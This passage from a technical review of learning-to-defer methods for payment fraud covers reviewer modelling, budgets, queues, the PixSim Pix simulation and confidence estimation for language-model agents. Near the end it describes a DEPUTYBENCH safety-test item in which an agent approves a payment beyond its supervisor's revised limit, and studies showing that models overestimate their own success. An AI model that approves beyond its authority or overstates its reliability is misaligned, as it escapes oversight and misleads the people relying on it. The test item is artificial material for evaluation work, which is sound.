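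They also used CIFAR-10H, which records how real people labelled the same pictures. Their method again had the highest accuracy at every team size, while one rival's accuracy fell from 89% with five annotators to 47% with twenty. But the task was naming animals and vehicles in small photographs, and the method requires every reviewer's answer for every training case, which no accounts department has.

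### Reviewers who change

A clerk may learn, get tired or leave, so a value of m measured last year may be wrong today. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then declines. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is also about reviewers who change.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, give an algorithm that learns case by case while reviewers come and go and their accuracy drifts. Its only feedback is whether the decision-maker it chose was right. Under certain technical conditions, its regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases. The bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks as cases accumulate, but halving it takes eight times as many cases.

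The algorithm sometimes picks an option at random so that it keeps learning about those it rarely uses. Under the schedule in the proof, it does so for 10% of cases around the thousandth and for 1% around the millionth. An agent choosing between release, block and one clerk would therefore block about one payment in 30 at random near its thousandth case. With B at €60, these random blocks alone would cost an average of about €2 per payment handled. A company could limit the random choices to which clerk gets an escalated case, but the published guarantee would no longer apply. The algorithm also needs to learn whether each decision was right, which may never become known for a blocked payment.

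In Dang and colleagues' main experiment, three simulated experts sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics, and each expert's accuracy on a topic drifted between perfect and random. The algorithm followed these changes and mostly asked experts about topics on which they were currently accurate. A reviewer's accuracy probably changes less than that, which makes it easier to follow. But it is also harder to measure, because fraud may take months to come to light, whereas each news story's topic was already known. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) is closer to payments in this respect, because its system learns from human feedback that arrives late and only for the cases it passed on. The penalty for asking also depends on how busy the experts are.

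### DeCCaF: one opinion per case

Alves and colleagues designed their method for the records that a fraud team really has, in which one analyst has looked at each alert. If all nine members of a team had to judge every alert to provide training data, the team would get through a ninth as many. The method's name, DeCCaF, stands for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It has three parts:

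- A classifier estimates the probability that a case is fraudulent.
- A second model takes the details of the case and the identity of an analyst, and estimates the probability that this analyst would judge it correctly. One model covers the whole team, so what it learns from one analyst's record can improve its estimates for another.
- A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best combination of choices under fixed limits, assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It maximises the total estimated probability of a correct decision while giving each analyst no more cases than they can handle.

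Assigning cases together helps because the best analyst for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Anna has a 95% chance of being right on case 1 and 90% on case 2, Ben has a 94% chance on case 1 and 60% on case 2, and each has time for one case. An agent that goes through the cases in order gives case 1 to Anna and case 2 to Ben, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two raises this to 1.84. Finding the best assignment becomes much harder with large batches, but Alves and colleagues got no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds.

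The researchers account for costs only through the training weights, with the cost ratio B/L set at 0.057. They derived this ratio from a 5.1% cutoff, which actually gives 0.054, but the difference is small compared with the range of ratios they tested.

The test data consists of a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. An alert model trained on the first three months flagged suspicious applications in the later months. The researchers assigned each alert to a random analyst to build a history of about 2,900 decisions per analyst, trained DeCCaF on that history, and tested it on later alerts. They required the system to divide the test cases about equally among the nine analysts and the classifier.

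The analysts are synthetic. A formula gives the probability that a particular analyst will misjudge an application, based on the application's details and the alert model's score. Each analyst has different weights in the formula, so they tend to make mistakes on different kinds of applications.

The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1. Alves and colleagues set the alert model to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications.

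| Legitimate cases flagged | Cost ratio | Reject all alerts | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
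| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, which is close to DeCCaF's average advantage over the one-vs-all method in the table. Its average saving over random assignment is about 13%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the one-vs-all method in five of the six scenarios. In the remaining scenario, which had a cost ratio of 0.0114 and fewer alerts, it did no better than the one-vs-all method or random assignment. At that ratio, the models of the analysts were worse than chance at ranking the analysts' chances of being right.

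Unlike DeCCaF, the one-vs-all method fits a separate model for each analyst and assigns cases one at a time to the best analyst who still has room. The results therefore do not show how much of the 8.4% comes from DeCCaF's shared model and how much from its solver. A company with two clerks and a simple way to divide the work might get little from either.

The analysts' skill was also partly built into the experiment. The researchers required every analyst's decisions to cost at least 30% less than rejecting all alerts, reasoning that a firm would not employ anyone worse. In the first two scenarios, the classifier barely improved on rejecting everything, so this rule made the analysts better than the classifier by assumption. The experiment does test whether a system can learn who is good at what from one opinion per case.

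Better assignment can't help with fraud that never raises an alert. With the stricter setting, the alert model caught 52.1% of the fraud in the later months, and the system accepted the rest without anyone looking at it.

### A simpler rule wins on FiFAR

Alves and colleagues' FiFAR dataset combines the same kind of bank-account applications with 50 synthetic analysts. Some rely heavily on the model's score, some look at only a few details, and some are more likely to reject older customers by mistake. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take. The researchers tested three methods under 300 combinations of team, workload and absence. Others can run similar tests by generating synthetic analysts with the group's OpenL2D software.

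The simplest of the three methods ignores the analysts' abilities. It rejects the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigns the next-highest to analysts at random until the analysts have no time left, and accepts the rest. The other two predict each analyst's errors and choose whom to ask, either case by case or for a whole batch at once.

With the full range of analysts, the simple method had the lowest cost in every setting, between 746 and 768, compared with 918 for the model alone. The batch method, which most resembles DeCCaF, came to between 765 and 789. Passing cases to people reduced the cost by about 18%, but trying to choose the right people made that reduction slightly smaller. The researchers suggest that the history contained too few frauds to learn from. It was also presumably spread more thinly than DeCCaF's, over 50 analysts instead of nine.

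The batch method did better when every analyst on the team had simple habits. With analysts who mostly followed the model's score, it cut the cost from about 815 to 783 in its best setting. Predicting reviewers' errors seems to help when those errors are regular enough to learn from the available records. A company can check this cheaply by fitting an error-predicting model on last year's reviews and seeing whether it predicts this year's mistakes better than each reviewer's average error rate does.

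The lowest cost, 682, came from a team of only the analysts biased against older customers. In that setting, the system wrongly rejected customers in one age group about four times as often as in the other. A rule that minimises cost will not correct such a bias unless the costs include it. An agent that learns from its clerks' records could therefore send more transactions to a clerk who is hard on small or foreign suppliers.

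### Simulated reviewers and real ones

The main objection to DeCCaF and FiFAR is that a formula generated the mistakes that the methods learned to predict. The researchers accept that a real system would need data from real experts, and they prefer such data where it exists. They used synthetic analysts because they knew of only two public datasets with enough separate human opinions, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and the other of 1,471 tweets.

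*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three real fraud analysts judged actual purchases that an online merchant's own model could not classify confidently. About half of the purchases were fraudulent. When the analysts saw the model's score alongside the purchase details, they were right 51% of the time, caught 25% of the fraud, and refused 19.6% of the legitimate purchases.

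The table compares these rates with the simulated ones and shows what each would mean for the €2,000 invoice with a €6 review. The rates for DeCCaF's analysts come from the scenario with a cost ratio of 0.057 and fewer alerts.

| Reviewers | m | f | 1 − m − f | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeimarani and colleagues, QR-code fraud (assumed) | 40% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.65% to 6.1% |
| Alves and colleagues, DeCCaF (simulated) | 17% | 28% | 0.55 | 1.4% to 9.8% |
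| Jesus and colleagues, with score (real) | 75% | 20% | 0.05 | none |

The two simulations assume very different kinds of mistakes, but the reviewer is about equally useful in both, and roughly ten times as useful as the real analysts were. With the real analysts' rates, a review could save at most about €3, so a €6 review would never be worthwhile. The agent should release the invoice if q is below 2.9% and block it otherwise.

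The real figures have three limitations. The analysts judged only about 200 purchases in this condition, so the true value of 1 − m − f could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.17. At 0.17, a review could save almost €10, and some reviews would be worth their cost. The purchases were also the merchant's hardest cases, and the analysts could not pass any of them to a senior colleague.

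Amarasinghe and colleagues also object that Jesus and colleagues raised the share of fraudulent purchases to 50%, from about 15% of those analysts review in the merchant's normal work. Analysts who expect fraud to be fairly rare may approve too many purchases when it is common, which would inflate m. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, 500 new purchases per condition, the real fraud rate and the option to escalate. They also measured money lost instead of accuracy. A missed fraud costs a multiple of the purchase price, and the cost of a wrong refusal depends on the chance of losing the sale and the chance of losing the customer's future business.

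In the first study, Jesus and colleagues found that explanations of the score made analysts more accurate than the score alone. The second study found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods helped. A company could be misled in the same way if it measures its clerks' accuracy on an artificial mix of invoices, or counts mistakes without regard to the amounts.

In the first study, analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the details of the purchase. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. If that holds for clerks, then m and f depend on what the agent shows them, and the agent may do better to withhold its score until the clerk has formed a view. The two studies' findings on scores differ enough that the company should test this with its own clerks before changing its procedure.

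Measuring how often a reviewer misses bad payments takes more bad payments than most companies have. To estimate a miss rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points, a company needs roughly 90 bad payments that the reviewer has judged. If 2% of escalated invoices are bad, the company needs about 4,600 reviews. Estimating separate rates for each clerk and each kind of invoice would take several times as many. Wrongly refused payments are easier to count for invoices than for card purchases, because a supplier who is owed money will usually complain.

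Alves and colleagues recommend occasionally sending each analyst some randomly chosen cases. Otherwise, an analyst who gets the hardest cases will look worse than colleagues with easy ones, both in the system's estimates and to a manager deciding on bonuses. A small company probably has only enough data to estimate one m and one f for all its clerks together. The company can then compute the band for the best and worst plausible values. With f at 3%, the €2,000 invoice at 2% should go to a clerk for any m from 15% to 50%, so the company does not need to know m exactly. At 10%, the decision depends on m. The agent should send the invoice to a clerk who misses 15% of bad payments, but if the clerk misses 40%, it should refuse the invoice or pay for the phone call.

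## Thresholds when reviewers are few and payments have deadlines

The review bands so far assume that a clerk is free whenever the agent sends an invoice for review. But a clerk who spends six hours a day on reviews of 7.2 minutes each can handle only 50 a day. If 120 invoices a day fall inside the review band, 70 of them will get no review, and the agent has to choose which. Deadlines make this harder, because some payment systems let a bank hold a suspicious payment for only half an hour.

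### The effective cost of a review

If the clerk makes no mistakes, a review saves the smaller of qL and (1 − q)B, before subtracting the cost of the review. If all reviews take equally long, the company saves the most by ranking the 120 invoices by this saving and having the clerk review the top 50. Suppose the 50th invoice saves €25. Reviewing another invoice means dropping that one, so the new invoice is worth reviewing only if it saves more than €25. The effective cost of a review is therefore €25, made up of the usual €6 and the €19 net saving that the company gives up on the dropped invoice.

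The effective cost replaces c in the formulas for the review band. For a €2,000 payment, the lower threshold rises from 0.3% to 1.25%.

| Payment (L) | Review band at €6 | Review band at €25 |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | 12% to 90% | 50% to 58% |
| €200 | 3% to 90% | 12.5% to 58% |
| €2,000 | 0.3% to 90% | 1.25% to 58% |
| €20,000 | 0.03% to 90% | 0.125% to 58% |

The €2,000 invoice with the new bank account has a 2% chance of being wrong, so a perfect review would save €40 on average, more than the review's effective cost of €25. A clerk who misses 40% of bad payments and refuses 3% of good ones would save only about €22, so the agent should release the payment without review.

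Ranking invoices by fraud score would give a worse result. A €50 invoice with a 30% chance of being bad would rank above the €2,000 invoice, but reviewing it would save only €15 on average. Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, make this argument about card fraud, where a bank can investigate only a few transactions. They train a model to rank cases by expected profit when staff time is limited and uncertain. On a wide variety of datasets, it earned a higher expected profit than a model trained only to predict which cases were fraudulent.

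When reviewers are scarce, slow reviews are the hardest to justify. At these prices, each minute the clerk spends on one review gives up €2.64 in savings from other reviews, on top of the cost of the clerk's time. If the €25 phone call to a supplier takes 30 minutes, its effective cost is about €104, which is more than any review of a €2,000 payment can save. When reviews differ in length, the company should rank cases by net saving per minute.

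A company can also use the effective cost to decide whether to hire more reviewers. An extra hour of reviewing covers about eight more invoices. If each review saves nearly €19 after its own cost, the hour is worth up to about €158 more than it costs.

### Spending a budget as payments arrive

A company can rank the day's invoices only once it has all of them. If they arrive one at a time, the agent has to decide whether to use a review now or keep it for a better case. Suppose the clerk has time for one more review, and the net saving from reviewing each invoice is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €50. If no more invoices are coming, the agent should use the review on any invoice with a positive saving. If one more is coming, reviewing that one would save €25 on average, so the agent should use the review now only if it would save more than €25. With two more to come, the threshold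 is €31.25. The threshold therefore falls towards the end of the day if the clerk still has time left.

*Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (2021) studies this problem when there are more fraud alerts than investigators can handle. Albright had solved it in 1974 with a system of differential equations. The 2021 paper presents a new method, proves that it is optimal, and tests it on simulated data and public fraud data.

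In budgeted online deferral, the system also has to learn how good the model and the expert are while it spends the budget. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, consider a fixed model, limited expert time and a stream of tasks whose mix may shift. They treat each task as a contextual bandit problem, in which the system sees the details of the task, picks the model or the expert, and learns only how that choice turned out. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), whose own budget covers expert answers during training, this lets Reid and colleagues use existing bandit algorithms with "knapsack" constraints, in which each choice also uses up part of a fixed stock.

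A simple way to stay within such a budget is to charge for reviews and adjust the charge after each period:

new charge = old charge + η × (reviews used − reviews budgeted)

The charge never goes below zero, and η sets how fast it changes. If the budget is 50 reviews a day and η is €0.50, a day with 60 reviews raises the charge by €5. The company doesn't need to forecast the day's invoices, but the charge rises only after the clerk is overloaded.

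*Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (Said, 2026) uses a charge of this kind in a simulated fraud system for shop payments. The system can send up to 15% of transactions to an analyst and up to 2% to a supervisor. As the analyst's budget fills, the charge rises and the model decides more of the uncertain cases itself. Transactions that look rural bypass the charge, because poor phone connections make honest rural payments look suspicious. The system caught 91% of the fraud, and the model alone caught 66%. But the analyst handled only 6.7% of transactions and the supervisor 0.5%, less than half of each budget, so the test shows little about how the charge works when reviewers are short of time.

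### What a queue adds

A daily limit such as DeCCaF's cap on each analyst's cases ignores how long a payment waits. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output. For a single reviewer and cases that arrive at random,

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v²)/2 × s

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average length of a review, and v is the standard deviation of review lengths divided by their average. The first factor is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

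An extra review also delays the payments behind it. The table shows the effect for one clerk whose reviews average 7.2 minutes and vary as much as Zeimarani and colleagues assumed. The costs are €4.30 for the clerk's time and, as an illustration, €2 for each hour a payment waits.

| Clerk busy | Average wait | Total waiting added by one more review | Effective review cost | Release a €2,000 payment below |
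|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | €4.80 | 0.24% |
| 80% | 21 minutes | 2 hours | €8.40 | 0.42% |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 8.5 hours | €21.30 | 1.1% |
| 95% | 98 minutes | 34 hours | €72.90 | 2.9% (no reviews) |

When a reviewer is busy 95% of the time, a review costs more than it can save on a €2,000 payment, so the agent should decide every such payment itself. A manager who keeps reviewers that busy to save on wages therefore can't use them for these payments without losing money.

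Bartolucci and Vivo also point out that mistakes which escape review can create later work for the reviewers. If investigating a fraud takes three hours, releasing a payment with a 2% error probability adds an average of 3.6 minutes of later work, half the time saved by skipping the review. A company whose clerks also investigate fraud should subtract this work from the time it expects to save by raising the threshold.

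The table uses a long-run average, but an agent can see how many cases are waiting right now. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a rule that uses this information. Let V(n) be the lowest expected future cost when n cases are with the reviewers. The system should escalate a case when

expected cost of deciding without a person ≥ review fee + V(n + 1) − V(n)

The difference V(n + 1) − V(n) is the shadow price of capacity, the future cost of adding one case to the queue. Wang and Rachev prove that this cost never falls as the queue grows, so the threshold for escalating rises with the backlog. The agent can look up its threshold in a table with one entry for each queue length.

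Changing the threshold can't make up for a lasting shortage of staff. If a firm's safety policy requires people to review 60 payments a day and its staff can review 50, the backlog grows by 10 a day. The firm has to hire more reviewers, accept fewer payments or relax the policy.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) brought such queues into learning to defer, using social-media posts as its example. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the threshold for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. In its main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for asking an expert, so without a queue the system should ask whenever its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. When experts are slow and waiting carries a small penalty, the threshold is at most about 69% with an empty queue and falls as the queue fills, until the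 queue is full and the system can't ask.

A rule that accounts for the review queue still needs calibration. On one set of medical exam questions, the model's confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy. A queue-aware rule that treated this confidence as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the excess loss of the best rule that learned the model's accuracy from expert feedback.

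### PixSim: testing rules against a deadline

Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim to study deadlines and irreversible payments, which neither of these queueing models includes. It simulates about 36 million payments made over 30 days by 1.08 million accounts on Brazil's Pix system. The simulated frauds are scams, account takeovers, fake refund requests and swapped QR codes. Mule accounts typically pass the stolen money on within about three minutes.

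A rule has to pass each payment, block it or raise an alert. An alert holds the payment for an analyst to review for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night, the limits in Brazil's rules. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. Analysts review alerts in the order they arrive.

The researchers took each input from a published source, fitted it to one published statistic, or listed it as an assumption. They fitted four inputs to central bank data for 2025, including the share of accounts that are active mules, and checked the results on fresh simulations. At full scale, the simulated recovery rate for 2025 was 9.6%, close to the actual 9.0%. For February to April 2026 it was 11.4%, well below the actual 14.2%. They reported this gap instead of adjusting the model to close it.

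They compared four main policies:

- Pass every payment.
- Alert payments above a fixed score, up to an hourly limit.
- Alert payments above a fixed score, and block those above a higher one without review.
- Alert payments above a score that rises as the queue grows.

The scores came from a model trained on the first ten days of each simulation, and the results cover the next twenty days. The table shows the share of victims' money that was permanently lost.

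| Analysts | Pass all | Alerts with hourly limit | Fixed thresholds plus blocking | Queue-aware threshold | Alerts that expired, fixed / queue-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, scheduled to match arrivals | 78.5% | 40.8% | 12.1% | 22.1% | 2% / 1% |
| Six, spread evenly over the day | 78.3% | 43.4% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 52% / 3% |
| Three, scheduled to match arrivals | 78.5% | 52.7% | 32.0% | 31.4% | 77% / 12% |

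The fixed rule does best with six well-scheduled analysts. With three, it loses this advantage because it keeps sending alerts that nobody has time to review. The queue-aware rule sends fewer alerts, and analysts finish reviewing most of them.

The alerts would keep about five analysts busy, so three should be able to review more than half of them. Yet 77% expired, probably because analysts who take the oldest alert first often start one with only a minute or two left, and the payment goes through before they finish. Starting with alerts that still have enough time for a review might keep many from expiring, but Zeimarani and colleagues did not test this.

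Rescheduling analysts is the least expensive improvement in the table. Moving the same number of analyst hours to the times when alerts arrive cut the fixed rule's expiry rate from 52% to 2% and more than halved its losses.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of taking the queue into account, because only the fixed rule can block payments without review. That ability gives the fixed rule its lead when there are enough analysts. It removes the most suspicious payments without using analyst time, and its automatic blocks stopped only about 43 legitimate payments in 20 days. The natural next step is to test a rule that both blocks automatically and takes the queue into account, which the study does not do.

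The losses also depend on every bank in Brazil using the same rule. When a victim's payment gets through, the rule can still stop the mule from passing the money on, which leaves it in an account where the recovery process can find it. A single bank that adopts the rule can count only on the payments it stops itself. With three analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped 40% of victims' money before it left, and the fixed rule stopped 24%. With six well-scheduled analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped 52% and the fixed rule stopped 57%.

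It is unclear at what team size the queue-aware rule starts to outperform the fixed one. In ten simulations with four analysts, the queue-aware rule's losses were 4.6 percentage points lower than the fixed rule's. The researchers then decided what would count as confirmation and ran ten new simulations. In those, the difference was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

No public data supports the assumed values for the analysts' speed and accuracy, the mix of frauds, or the harm from a wrong block. Nobody has published how well real banks' models detect fraud on Pix either, so the 12.1% is not a forecast of what a bank would lose. The ranking of the rules is more reliable, but it applies only to the versions tested, whose settings the researchers chose using other simulations and then kept fixed.

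### When scores bunch at the top

PixSim also shows how a queue-aware threshold can fail completely. Adding increasing amounts of random noise to the model's scores lowered its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks payments, and pushed many honest payments close to the maximum score of 1.

The queue-aware rule could raise its threshold only to 0.999. Once thousands of payments scored above that, it raised an alert for every one of them, however long the queue was. At an AUC of 0.87, 99% of its alerts expired, and it stopped at most 0.5% of victims' money from leaving. When fraud increased fivefold with no added noise, the threshold also reached the 0.999 cap, and 56% of the alerts expired.

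The fixed rule failed in a different way, by blocking too many honest payments. Its blocking threshold was meant to catch only the very highest scores, but with enough noise the threshold reached 1, the maximum score, and the rule blocked every payment with that score. At an AUC of 0.70, it blocked about 423,000 honest payments in 20 days. The harm from these blocks and the fraud it missed totaled 7.8 times the money at risk, which was worse than passing every payment.

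One remedy is to alert a share of payments instead of all those above a score. Zeimarani and colleagues tested a version that alerts the top share

k = k₀ / (1 + 0.25 × alerts waiting per analyst)

where k₀ is a fixed starting share. With four alerts waiting for each analyst, it alerts half as many payments as with an empty queue. This version still worked at an AUC of 0.82, but it too failed at 0.70. With good scores it lost more than the ordinary queue-aware rule, by 1.2 percentage points with six analysts and 8.5 points with three.

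Ranking by expected saving should also help, because payments with the same score usually differ in amount. A company can watch for the problem by counting the payments each day that score at or near the maximum.

### Reviewers who tire

The queueing models don't account for reviewers getting tired over the day. FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, accounts for the fact that each case it hands to a person leaves them a little more tired for the cases that follow. It treats the day's hand-overs as a constrained sequential decision problem, in which each choice affects later ones and some running total has to stay within limits.

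FALCON assigns each case to the person or the AI model based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. It receives a point if the answer is right. The share of cases that goes to the person must stay within a set range, such as 55% to 65%. During training, a penalty for handing over cases rises whenever the share is too high, and a second penalty pushes the share back up when it is too low. The first penalty works like the charge for reviews described earlier.

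After a brief warm-up, the simulated reviewers' accuracy declines along an S-shaped curve. In the harshest setting, it drops from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

The researchers compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, and averaged accuracy over different divisions of work between person and AI. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, FALCON scored 74.0% and the best of the other methods scored 71.0%. On the other three sets, FALCON led by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Its lead on CIFAR-100 grew to 4.2 points when the people tired faster than those in its training.

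The researchers also tried a fatigue curve from an earlier study, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best when the simulated reviewers followed this curve, although the images were of colon tissue. The method assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session. It also counts correct answers instead of money.

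For the €2,000 invoice, fatigue on this scale matters less than a long queue. If a clerk's detection rate fell from 78% to 66% while the clerk still refused 3% of good payments, the review band would narrow from 0.5%–10.5% to about 0.6%–7.1%. The lower threshold hardly moves, whereas keeping the clerk busy 90% of the time instead of 50% raises it more than fourfold. A company can get some of the benefit without FALCON by giving clerks breaks and scheduling the most valuable reviews early in the session.

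### When the queue is full

If a held payment goes through when its time runs out, escalating a very suspicious payment can be worse than blocking it. Suppose a share e of alerts expire and those payments then go through. With a perfect reviewer, and no cost for an expired alert except the fraud itself, escalating costs

(1 − e)c + eqL

This is less than the cost of blocking when

q < (B − (1 − e)c) / (B + eL)

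The lower threshold stays at c/L, because a payment whose alert expires is no worse off than one the agent released at once. The upper threshold falls steeply. For the €2,000 payment with a €6 review:

| Alerts that expire | Block above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 12% | 18% |
| 77% | 3.7% |

At the 77% expiry rate of PixSim's fixed rule, a payment that is 20% likely to be fraudulent has an expected cost of €309 if the agent escalates it and €48 if the agent blocks it. An agent that keeps its 90% threshold and relies on reviews that probably won't happen will let a lot of fraud through.

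A better default avoids most of this loss. Just before the time runs out, the agent can decide as it would have with no reviewer, using the cutoff of B/(L + B), or 2.9% for the €2,000 invoice. Apart from the delay, an expired alert is then no worse than never asking, and the original review band of 0.3% to 90% applies again at any expiry rate. Brazil's rules allow this, because a bank may refuse a payment before the hold ends. In PixSim, every payment whose alert expired went through, so the simulation doesn't show how much a better default would save.

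The right cutoff depends on B, the harm done by a refusal. If the €2,000 were an employee's wages and refusing the payment did €500 of harm, the cutoff would be 20%. A single default for all payments doesn't account for differences in that harm. Said's system refuses payments from blacklisted accounts when the supervisor has no time left, which makes sense only if those accounts are risky enough to justify refusal.

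The third choice is to delay the payment. This is often best for supplier invoices, because an invoice due in ten days can wait until tomorrow with almost no harm. For an instant payment, the rules may forbid a longer hold, and a customer standing at a till will not wait for one. Delay helps only if the clerk will have time later. It can move Monday's extra invoices to a quiet Tuesday, but if 60 invoices need review every day and the clerk can handle 50, the backlog reaches 50 by the end of the first working week.

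## Language-model agents that decide when to ask

The rules so far start from an error probability, q, which a company can get by calibrating a fraud classifier's scores. A language-model agent may read an invoice, look up the supplier, find the purchase order and enter the payment without producing a probability that the payment is wrong.

The agent also takes several steps per payment, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. The same model usually does the work and decides whether to ask for help, so whatever misled it about the invoice can also mislead it about the need to ask. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for office agents, includes an accounts-payable task with this kind of trap. A supervisor asks the agent to register a payment of 86,400 and to approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file gives a limit of 100,000, but a notice issued four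 days ago cut it to 50,000. The agent should register the payment and send the approval to the finance manager. An agent that stops at the first file will see no reason to ask and will approve the payment.

### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to estimate how likely a model is to be right is to ask it, but its stated confidence is usually too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated it. On one set of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, *Blind Spots* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. A company can correct a steady overestimate by recalibrating, but only if the model tends to state higher confidence when it is right.

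**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token. If the agent must answer with a single token for "pay" or "hold", the company can read off the probability of "pay". That number still needs calibration, because the probability that the model writes "pay" can differ from the probability that paying is correct. It is also less informative for models that reason at length, because much of their uncertainty appears in the reasoning and is gone by the time they answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in four of seven tests of reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

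**Agreement** means running the agent several times and counting how often it reaches the same answer. It takes about ten times as much computing, according to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026). It is also too coarse for payments, because ten identical answers cannot show that q is below 0.3%. Showing that would take hundreds of runs per invoice, even if the mistakes were independent.

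When a model gets a task wrong, it often makes the same mistake on repeated attempts. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four recent models simulated banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. One task was to divide $40,000 among business partners. Gemini 4 Argon got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven, and all 15 wrong attempts paid out the same amounts. A confidence score based on agreement between attempts would have rated Gemini's answer as certain. Comparing different models may not help either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models predict whether attempts at programming tasks would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

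Few studies compare these measures directly. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) reports no known earlier work that compared them systematically across a range of agents. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three measures on 50 hard science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31 against about 0.2 for the others, but stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, either result could be due to chance.

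The fourth source is **a separate model**, trained on past cases to predict when the language model is wrong. It can use the other three measures as inputs, but it needs cases with known outcomes. A company without such cases could try the method in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which estimates confidence in the parts of a single run and combines the estimates. The method was better calibrated than stated confidence on three sets of agent tasks.

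### An error predictor for content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a model to determine which content moderation cases should go to a person. A language model first decides whether a text or video breaks a rule, or answers that the evidence or the rule is unclear. A simple statistical model then uses the language model's token probabilities, stated confidence and any "unclear" answer to estimate the chance that the decision is right. If that estimate is below a cutoff, the case goes to a person.

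Of about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o mini, the predictor escalated 148, while the best rule based on token probabilities alone escalated 331. Removing any group of inputs made the predictor worse. Token probabilities mattered most for most models, and removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5 to 15%. Step-by-step reasoning made the language model more confident without improving its calibration, so Bachar and colleagues excluded it.

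The reported cost was $38 with the predictor, compared with $132 for the token-probability rule and $127 for trusting every decision. This overstates the savings because the cost formula counts each caught error twice. It adds the cost of errors that get through, then also subtracts the cost of a mistake whenever a reviewer catches one. The published accuracy scores imply that the predictor caught about 105 of 150 errors. A review in this study costs 64% as much as a mistake, so the 45 missed errors and 148 reviews together cost about as much as 140 mistakes, compared with 150 for trusting every decision. The saving is therefore about 7%, not the reported 70%, although the predictor still easily beats the token-probability rule, which costs about as much as 245 mistakes.

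Results on videos were weaker. For two of the nine language models, using the predictor cost more than trusting every decision, even by the study's own accounting.

A predictor would need to be more precise for payments. With a lower threshold of 0.3%, it would have to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. A few hundred known errors are too few to check whether it can.

### Eight models and their thresholds

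Some companies may skip the predictor and let the agent decide when to ask a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how language models make this choice, using eight models from four families and records of real human decisions. The models had to predict hotel cancellations, loan approvals, which comments people would label toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas, served as a check.

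In the loan task, the model reads an application, predicts whether the lender approved it, and then either acts on its prediction or escalates. The prompt usually includes a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers compared escalation rates across hints and fitted a line to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

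If a model acts only when its accuracy is above such a threshold, t, Chow's rule implies that a mistake costs 1/(1 − t) times as much as a review. The last column of the table gives the implied cost of a mistake when a review costs €6.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
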